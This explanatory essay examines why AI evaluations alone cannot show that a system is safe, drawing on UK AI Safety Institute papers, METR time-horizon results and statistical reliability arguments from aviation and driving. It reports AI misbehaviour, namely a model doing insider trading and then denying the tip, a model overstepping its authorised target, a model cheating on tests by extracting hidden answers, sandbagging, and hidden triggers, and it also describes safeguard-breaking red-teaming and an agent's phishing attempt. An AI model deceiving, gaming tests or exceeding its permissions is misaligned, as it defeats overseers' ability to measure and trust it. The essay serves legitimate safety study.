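# Why testing AI systems cannot by itself establish that they are safe, and why governments fund foundational safety research as well

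## What did the UK government mean by saying that evaluations are not enough?

An evaluation of an AI system is a structured assessment of properties that affect its safety. Testers usually give the system tasks or prompts and score what it does. Most of the systems they test are general-purpose and run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or operate other programs. The companies that build these systems evaluate them before release, and several governments now do too.

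The United Kingdom opened the AI Safety Institute, the first state-backed organisation for this work, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the Institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government made evaluations the Institute's first job but wrote that evaluations "alone are not sufficient" to ensure the safe development and use of advanced AI. It therefore also assigned the Institute foundational safety research, which studies how to understand, build and govern safe AI systems rather than testing a particular system before its release.

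### What evaluators do

The simplest evaluation is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions that testers can put to different models. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described a set of 101 microbiology questions on which language models' accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Benchmarks are quick and cheap to run, but testers can learn little from a score about what a person could do with the answers.

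In an adversarial test, a form of red-teaming, testers attack a system's safeguards, the measures meant to stop its capabilities from being misused or causing accidents. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its outputs. The Institute and the company Faculty AI tested the models of 2023 in this way. Using basic prompting techniques, they broke the safeguards immediately and got help with a task that had both peaceful and harmful uses. More sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours, and fairly unskilled people could carry them out. In some cases the safeguards did not trigger, so the testers did not need to attack them.

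Agent tasks test whether a system can carry out a chain of actions with tools such as a web browser. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gave one agent a single instruction, to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the exercise. The agent planned a phishing attack, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email. But it failed to finish setting up either an email account to send it from or a fake university website to collect the password.

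An uplift study measures whether an AI system makes people more capable by comparing those who have it with those who have only existing tools such as internet search. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a January 2024 RAND Corporation study on planning biological attacks, in which participants' own expertise was more likely to affect a plan's success than access to a language model. The comparison group is essential. When the Institute and the security firm Trail of Bits examined whether language models help novices carry out cyberattacks, experts scored the models on each stage of an attack, but nobody measured how novices would have performed without a model. The finding that models might help with a limited number of tasks therefore rested on expert judgement.

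The models in these examples are long out of date, but evaluators still use all four kinds of test. The tests do not all measure the same property. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". A system can therefore have a capability and still fail a test of it because of a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or a safeguard that blocks the answer. To avoid this, testers work on elicitation, which means getting a system to show its full capability. The AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists methods that include better prompts, software tools, further training on similar tasks and deliberately breaking safeguards. Even with these methods, the Institute wrote, it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the upper limit of what a well-motivated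 user might achieve with a system.

Propensity is what a system tends to do when left to choose. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, built a simulated company in which a language model managed a stock portfolio. The researchers told the model that insider trading is illegal, put it under pressure over the firm's losses, and then had a simulated colleague pass it an insider tip. They knew the model could place a trade and wanted to find out whether it would. It bought the stock 70% of the time, and when its simulated manager asked about the tip, it frequently denied having one. The AI Safety Institute, which showed the work at the November 2023 summit, cautioned that a single staged example cannot show how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

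*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper in the field by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, drew this distinction between "dangerous capability" evaluations and "alignment" evaluations. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the practical reason for separating the two: testers need to know a system's capabilities to identify the hazards it poses, and its propensities (how it tends to behave) to judge how likely those hazards are to end in harm. Safeguards are a separate matter, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still have the knowledge, and a user who gets past the refusal can obtain it.

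All the tests above are black-box tests, in which the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs. White-box testing also inspects the system's internal workings, such as the patterns of activity inside a model as it computes an answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes black-box testing as insufficient for a rigorous safety assessment and cites studies in which it detected too few of the risks. It also notes that giving testers deeper access may raise security concerns for developers.

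### From a test result to a risk

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. It describes risk management as identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process, with tests of AI models as one of many tools for analysis. The word "evaluate" can be confusing because risk managers use it to mean comparing a risk with a standard of what is acceptable, while AI testers use it to mean measuring something about a model. Someone else still has to work out what the testers' measurement means for the probability and severity of harm.

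Capability tests "alone cannot express risk", as Ziosi and colleagues put it. Suppose a model answers virology questions as well as a specialist does. To get from that score to a risk, an assessor needs a threat model, which describes who could cause harm with the system and by which steps. The assessor has to ask questions that the score doesn't settle, including who would want a biological weapon, whether they could find the same information through a search engine, which laboratory skills they would still lack, and how many people a successful attack would hurt.

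The AI Safety Institute reached the same view after a year of testing. It wrote that it could not turn evaluation results into risk assessments without detailed risk modelling, and that such modelling often requires highly sensitive information about particular paths to harm and the people who might take them. AI companies and universities rarely hold such information, which is one reason for a state to do the modelling itself.

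### The two halves of the argument

The UK Government gave the new Institute three functions: to develop and conduct evaluations, to drive foundational safety research, and to help governments, companies, academics and the public exchange information, on a voluntary basis. Its case for the second function takes up two sentences. The first is the statement that evaluations alone are not sufficient. The other supplies the reasons: there may be "fundamental limitations" to how well evaluations can assess risks, and governing AI effectively takes "capabilities other than risk assessment". ("Capabilities" here means things a government is able to do, not abilities of an AI system.)

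The claim about limitations concerns measurement, and the government hedged it with "may". It said more specifically elsewhere in the paper that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a system's capabilities or to assure anyone that its safeguards work. It offered no experiment or proof, so in 2023 the claim was a conjecture. The word "fundamental" matters because better evaluations could fix limitations that exist only because the field is young. If some limitations would remain however much testing improved, assessors would need another kind of evidence, such as an understanding of how a model produces its behaviour.

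The government makes its claim about governance without qualification, and the claim would hold even if testing were perfect. If a flawless test showed that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the government would know about the danger. But the test would not remove the knowledge from the model, give officials a way to check that the developer keeps its promises about safeguards, or prepare hospitals for an outbreak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides safety research along similar lines into four areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are in use, and making society resilient to failures. Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that efforts to prevent harm were not enough.

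A reader can accept either claim without the other. Someone who expects the science of testing to mature may doubt that its limits are fundamental but still agree that governments need more than measurements. More money for testing would address that person's worries about measurement but not the governance problem.

The reasoning also has a gap. The government concluded from these two claims that the Institute should "therefore" pursue foundational research, but effective governance might equally require legal powers, inspectors or a duty to report accidents, none of which research supplies. The governance claim supports research only to the extent that governance lacks technical knowledge. The government evidently thought that much of what was missing was technical knowledge, and the projects it proposed show what kind it had in mind.

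### What research the Institute proposed

It described three kinds of project. The first was tools for governance, such as secure ways to fine-tune a system (train it further) on sensitive data, ways to find bias in training data, and ways to verify that a company complies with regulation. These mainly address the governance claim.

The second was a better science of evaluations, which responds to the claim about measurement. Besides designing new tests, the Institute was to work out which claims a given test can support. It might also study the "evaluation-capability gap", the paper's term for evaluators underestimating what a system can do, and look for ways to measure diffuse effects of AI on society that no single-model test would capture.

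The third kind of research was new approaches to safer systems, limited to directions that others had neglected. The examples are studies of how new capabilities emerge in training, methods for reducing the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants, and ways to release open-source models responsibly. They include both work that would improve the assessment of risk and work that would reduce the risk itself.

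Three months later the AI Safety Institute repeated that evaluations alone were "not sufficient", but with a different emphasis. The only reason it gave at that point was the need for technical advances that would support new forms of governance, make AI development safer and protect society. It attributed the weaknesses of its tests to a "nascent science" and did not repeat the suggestion that some of them might be fundamental. Its research topics had also moved towards the models themselves: eliciting capabilities and breaking safeguards, explaining model behaviour, intervening in it, and finding new approaches to alignment. Funding for outside researchers came later.

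### What the Institute disclaimed, and what it claimed

The UK Government said that the AI Safety Institute would not designate any system as "safe", take responsibility for decisions to release one, or act as a regulator. The government also said, in the paper's definition of evaluations, that they are not a "pass/fail test". In 2024 the Institute described its role as a "secondary check" and said that it gave developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy.

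The government's reasons were partly scientific and partly about responsibility. In October 2024, the AI Safety Institute still judged the field too young for independent evaluators to certify a system as safe. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then the Institute's director and chief technology officer, also insisted that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that companies are ultimately responsible for the safety of their models. Better tests would not change who is responsible. Any public body also has an interest in avoiding blame for a product it did not build, so these disclaimers alone are weak evidence about what testing can establish.

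The government still saw the tests as useful. It set the Institute a mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and it expected evaluations to inform decisions and give early warning of some of the most concerning risks. This is a more modest job than certification, which would require tests that miss no serious danger. An early warning system is useful even if it catches only some dangers in time.

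The AI Safety Institute has described how the warnings were meant to work. Automated tests, which take a few days, cover many areas at low accuracy. If they show a worrying rise in some capability, testers spend another week or two on manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming. If the concern persists, they spend several weeks on full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The Institute called this scheme an ideal it was still working towards, and acknowledged that the quick first tests may miss a danger, in which case they would not trigger the deeper ones.

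By November 2024 the UK government had evaluated 16 models. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, says that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models were dangerous either.

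## What can a test of an AI system prove, and what can it not?

Those companies could not rule out a danger because it is far easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a practice server, it can break into at least that kind of server. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have failed to elicit it. Test results can therefore give a lower bound on a model's capability, but not an upper bound.

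*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) builds a wider argument on this difference. Barnett and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. The paper examines safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These arguments often assume that a model probably cannot do harm with a dangerous capability it did not show in tests, and that testers will see warning signs before a later model becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart think neither assumption has enough support.

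A test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but only for tasks like the ones in the test. If a model answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, testers can expect a similar score on more questions from that set. The model may do better or worse against an attacker's real target, which does not come from the set. The success also has to be genuine, because a model that has memorised the answers could pass without having the skill. If it is genuine, governments and companies know that their protective measures must at least cover what the model has already done.

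### Why a failure leaves the question open

Testers always measure a model with a particular prompt, a set of tools and an allowance of computing time. A different combination can raise the score, and so can further training. Barnett and Thiergart's argument rests on the claim that testers have no principled way to tell when they have found the best combination. A low score therefore reflects only how the model performed in the set-ups they tried, and someone else may later find one that produces a higher score.

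Barnett and Thiergart's main example involves models and tools that are now outdated. CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, included programs with buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write more data into a section of memory than it can hold. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, exploited 5% of them. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its steps. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws when given one attempt and 100% when given several. The original score had understated what the model could do by a factor of 20. This is a dramatic case, and Barnett and Thiergart note that on other benchmarks a given model's scores have risen steadily.

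METR (2026) found a much smaller effect when it was moving its tests from one software framework, Vivaria, to another, Inspect, and ran the same tasks with five models in both. It reports results as a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, and the older GPT-4o had 9.2 and 6.0 minutes. Both models scored significantly higher in Vivaria, which METR took as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to scaffolding. It reported no such advantage for the other three models, and o3's advantage disappeared on a larger set of tasks. But METR compared two general-purpose set-ups and didn't search for the best one for each model, so its result doesn't rule out larger gains from better scaffolding.

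Models can also learn from material in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A model might narrowly fail at every step of a dangerous task in testing, then succeed when a user supplies worked examples of those steps. Testers would find it hard to predict which steps a model could learn this way.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that when a model fails a test for a capability, the failure alone is not even strong evidence, let alone proof, that the capability is absent. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the testers were to find the capability if the model had it. Call that probability d, and let p be the assessors' probability, before the test, that the model has the capability. If a model without the capability never passes, a failure lowers the probability from p to p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). Suppose assessors start at 50%. A failure lowers that to about 9% if the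 testers would have found the capability 90% of the time, but only to about 41% if they would have found it 30% of the time. A failure after a serious effort can therefore be substantial evidence, but the testers need some way to estimate d, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that they have no principled one.

Tests of propensity have the same asymmetry. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what they had permission to do. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its September 2026 model, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards. This proves that GPT-5.6 Sol will sometimes overstep. GPT-6 Astra went beyond the target in 0% of cases, which is good news about the situations OpenAI tried but can't prove that the model would behave the same way in others,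 especially if it can recognise a test.

### Could testers outdo every attacker?

Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about testing for misuse by people. To judge that risk, testers need to know only what attackers could get a model to do, not everything it could ever do. If testers found every route to harm that an attacker could exploit, and could not exploit any of them with the model's help, they could reasonably conclude that the model did not add to the risk of misuse. This requires testers to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current testing falls short of this, because testers either overlook important threats or fail to get the model's best performance.

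Testers could benefit from access that attackers lack. A developer can let them use a version without safety training or train the model further on the dangerous task. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for example, OpenAI supplied a version it called "railfree" and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. An attacker who has only the public product has to get past its safeguards before looking for the model's best performance.

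Testers lose the advantage of their special access if attackers get the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can remove the safety training, train the model further and run it with any tools they like. If a developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them, attackers have essentially the same access as testers, and more time. Testers have to finish before the model's release, while attackers can go on applying new methods to the same copy for years, and the developer cannot recall it. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined states could steal the weights of leading models. A safety case that relies on testers' special access therefore also relies on the company's security.

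How skilled the testers must be depends on the attackers they are trying to outdo. They can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state with specialist staff and large resources. Because a state's abilities are classified, the testers may not know how far behind they are. Barnett and Thiergart add that a capable attacker may have little reason to put effort into a model less skilled than its own staff. That changes if the model makes an attack much cheaper or allows it on a scale that people could not manage. The condition is thus most realistic when the model's weights are well guarded and the attackers have modest skill, and even then testers can check only the threats they have thought of.

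Comparing testers with attackers does not help with risks from a system that acts on its own against its developers' intentions. Such a system might use abilities that no human tester had brought out, so outperforming other people would not be enough. It might also underperform on purpose during the test.

### Can tests of today's model predict the next one?

Developers would like a warning before they build a dangerous model. They usually test for a precursor capability, a simpler skill they expect to appear before the dangerous one. A company worried about automated cyberattacks might, for instance, test whether its model can exploit a known flaw, because it expects that skill to appear before the ability to discover and exploit new ones. The gap between the two skills, which some companies call a safety buffer, should give the company time to add protections. Barnett and Thiergart found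 this idea stated in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and implied in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The method can fail because the tests are too far apart, so that a model acquires both the precursor and the dangerous capability between one test and the next. This may happen if the gap between the two is smaller than the company expected. The method can also fail because there is no warning period. A single improvement in training might produce both capabilities at once, or the dangerous one might arrive without the precursor. More frequent testing would help with the first problem but not the second.

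It is hard to decide how often to test. A company that retests each time its training computation grows by a fixed amount could miss gains from better algorithms, or from scaffolding added after training. The pace of progress can also change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a test schedule designed for the earlier period would allow about twice as much progress between tests. METR called the estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

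The record of forecasts is mixed. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves without permission. METR then tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found a low-risk improvement in line with the trend. It had also checked for important changes in how OpenAI built and trained the model and found none, so the forecast was about a small change of a familiar kind.

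Bolder forecasts have been less accurate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher reviewed their own 14 January predictions for the whole of 2026 and, only a month after making them, called the software forecasts "much too conservative". Another group used data up to April 2026 to predict how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The group's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the September 2026 model at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, although the estimate is rough and the model was close to the top of the group's tests.

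If the danger is misuse, a missed forecast need not be disastrous, because the company can still test the finished model and decide not to release it. Barnett and Thiergart think a late discovery could be much worse if the model itself is pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could cause harm during training, or while the company was using it internally, before anyone ran the pre-release tests.

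### When a model outgrows the test

METR's time horizon is a well-documented case of a measure running out of room. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human expert, β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model completes and longer ones that it fails. If the model completes nearly all the tasks, a horizon just beyond the longest tasks fits the results almost as well as one several times longer.

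METR anticipated this and enlarged its suite in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take a person 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger suite "nearly saturated". When METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, its confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability.

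The choice of statistical method also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. In May, it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

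GPT-5.6 Sol brought a further problem, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffolding. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
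|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of handling attempts that involved cheating has a drawback. Counting such an attempt as a failure may underrate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not show. Leaving the attempts out left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. The choice also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

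METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well have been sound, but METR's own test did not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. An assessor who distrusted OpenAI's scores or expected a break in the trend would have had less reason to accept METR's conclusion.

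Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people have made too much of the ceiling of METR's tests. He points out that a model reaches it only because METR asks for 50% success, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room if METR requires 80% or 95%. He is right that 50% is a low success rate for someone who wants to rely on a model at work, but an attacker may be content with it. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, give a 97% chance of at least one success. But attempts are often not independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help an attacker mainly with the mixed group, and only if the attacker could tell which attempt had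 worked.

METR has since raised the ceiling by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the updated results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One of the new tasks asked models to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand and need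 checking against METR's own.

If these estimates are roughly right, a new suite whose longest useful tasks were four times the best model's current horizon would be long enough for only about seven months, the time that horizon would take to double twice. METR would then need even longer tasks, which are expensive to test on people.

Independent analyses of METR's results support the trend of rapid improvement more strongly than the exact horizon measured for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that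 take people about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### How far do safety margins and further training help?

Defenders of testing can accept most of this and reply that nobody needs an exact upper bound. A developer needs to know only that a model is well below the dangerous level. The developer can test the model harder than an attacker is likely to, train it on the dangerous task to bring out hidden ability, and add protections while its results are still well below that level.

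This reasoning worked in METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, but the top of its range was 5 hours 50 minutes, more than twice as long. It judged the risks from automated research and self-copying to be low across that range, so an error of that size would not have changed its conclusion.

A developer must still decide how large the safety margin should be. In METR's comparison, o3's time horizon was about a fifth longer in the older framework than in the newer one, while Project Naptime's scaffolding multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on buffer overflows by 14, even without repeated attempts. The two results use different scales and cannot give a single rule, but they suggest that a margin based on the usual gain from better tools would be too small for the exceptional gains it is meant to cover. The margin must also cover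 improvements that outsiders discover after release. This is easier if the developer controls access to the model and can retest it than if the weights are public.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that further training could bring out abilities for which people can supply examples, such as exploiting known security flaws, even in a model that was holding back. They argue that it fails for superhuman abilities and new kinds of attack because "We can't train on examples we don't have."

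This goes too far for some tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This requires a way to check the answer but no worked example, so testers could reward a model for any working break-in, including one no human had thought of. Newsroom America's summary notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics for this reason, and that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Finding a method for growing a dangerous virus is one of the harder cases, because testers would need laboratory work to find out whether each attempt had succeeded.

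The defenders' reply is therefore strongest for a closely guarded model, a known threat and a skill whose results testers can check quickly. It also requires a test that the model still fails. METR could give a plausible upper limit for the true figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it had only a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview, so a developer could not have used that result to work out how much margin was left.

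## How much testing would it take to show that harm is rare enough?

Barnett and Thiergart objected that testers cannot say how likely they were to find a capability. Testers can calculate this for one kind of danger, if a model behaves harmfully at random in a fixed share of its uses and they draw their tests from the same mix of requests that users will send. The chance of catching the behaviour then depends only on how common it is and how many tests they run.

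Call the behaviour's frequency ε. One test misses it with probability 1 − ε, and m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is slightly less than e^(−mε). If the testers accept a probability η of missing it, they need about

m = ln(1/η) / ε

For η = 5%, ln(1/η) is about 3, so the number of tests needed is about three divided by the behaviour's frequency. That means 3,000 tests for a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand uses and 3 million for one that occurs once in a million. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number by only about half, but each tenfold fall in frequency multiplies it by ten.

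The formula also works in reverse. After 3 million tests with no harmful behaviour, testers can be 95% confident that its frequency is below one in a million. If the frequency were one in a million or higher, they would see no harmful behaviour in that many tests at most 5% of the time. If the behaviour appears once, they need about 4.7 million tests in total to make the same claim.

Running 3 million tests is feasible when each is a short written exchange. If each test is a task that takes an agent an hour, the tests need about 340 years of running time, although many copies of the agent can share the work. Someone must also judge the results. If an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless result in a thousand, people have about 3,000 false alarms to check. If it misses half of the real failures, the testers need twice as many tests.

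A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high. At that rate, a model that handled 100 million requests a day would misbehave about 100 times a day, and 3 million tests would equal only 43 minutes of its use.

### What aircraft and cars taught engineers

Safety engineers faced this problem decades ago. Civil airliners were commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement as usually stated excluded software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini considered unreasonable.

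By the formula above, showing with 95% confidence that software meets this requirement takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli from the same year, gives a stricter example, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy of such a system would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

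Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an engineer should believe after a period without failures. If the engineer knew nothing about the program beforehand and has watched it run for t₀ hours without failing, they calculate the probability that it will run for another t hours as

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 95% chance of surviving the next 53. An engineer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. Good reasons to trust the program in advance would shorten the test, but most of the confidence would then come from those reasons. An engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million essentially has to believe before testing begins that the program will run that long without failing.

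Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief and found most of it weak. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nobody had a view of it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, far below the certainty an airliner needs. Engineers can have separate teams write versions of the same program and let them vote on the output, but experiments showed that the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement.

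Regulators approved computer-controlled aircraft anyway. According to *Design for Validation*, the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. The international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also says such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The two papers from 1993 showed that confidence in computer-controlled aircraft had to come mainly from something other than hours of testing, not that the aircraft were unsafe.

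Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, they used 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the standard to meet. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

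Measuring the death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the same rate would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads, so the developer would need only about 4 million injury-free miles to show that the injury rate was no worse than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

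Engineers have criticised the report. Ladkin (2025) complained on a system-safety mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that it cites neither of the 1993 papers. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also objects, more substantially, that the calculation ignores everything about a car except the miles it has driven. Nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions, so the better question is how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. That question is more realistic, but engineers still have to justify their initial confidence.

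Butler and Finelli found one case in which testing could establish very high reliability. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. A popular language model, at the other extreme, may receive more than a thousand requests a second. But developers can run many identical copies of a model cheaply, which they can't do with an aircraft. Testers can therefore examine one-in-a-million behaviours in short exchanges, but running 3 billion tests on every new version would be very expensive, and running that many hour-long tests seems impractical.

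### When the tests do not resemble use

All these calculations assume that tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability can vary greatly from one user to another, and that engineers did not know how to convert results from one setting to another. In the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how large testers' errors can be when tests and real use differ. In one example, a self-driving car encounters snow on very few of its test drives, but its eventual owner lives in a snowy region and drives through snow on almost every trip.

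Srivastava compares two models. One is safe, and the other behaves identically unless the input contains a trigger. Let ε be the probability that a test contains the trigger and δ the probability that an input in real use does. L is the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The testers draw m random tests and use the results to estimate the average harm in real use. Whatever method they choose, their average error on at least one of the two models is no smaller than

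(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose the trigger appears in one test in a million but in a tenth of real uses, and always causes the worst harm. Then ε = 10⁻⁶, δ = 0.1 and L = 1, and the true risk is 0 for the safe model and 0.1 for the unsafe one. With 100,000 tests, the average error is at least about 0.023. The table shows how this minimum falls as the testers run more tests.

| Number of tests | Chance that no test contains the trigger | Minimum average error |
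|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.023 |
| 1 million | 37% | 0.009 |
| 3 million | 5% | 0.001 |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 0.000001 |

There is a 90% chance that none of the 100,000 tests contains the trigger. In that case, the two models produce identical results, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart, and an estimate close to one model's true risk is far from the other's. The testers' best achievable error is at least 0.023 and may be higher. It is at most 0.05, because they could ignore their results and always answer 0.05, which would be wrong by 0.05 for both models.

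The testers can't tell whether the 3 million tests in the table are enough, because they don't know what the trigger is and so don't know ε. If the trigger appeared in one test in a billion, they would need 3 billion tests. A clean record shows only that the trigger is rare in the tests, not how common it is in real use.

Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst cases and do not imply that typical models have hidden triggers. If harm occurs in a tenth of real uses, as in the example, 30 uses would reveal it with 95% probability, so a small trial release would probably expose the problem. This works only if someone recognises the harm when it happens and society can tolerate a few cases, so it would not be an acceptable way to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

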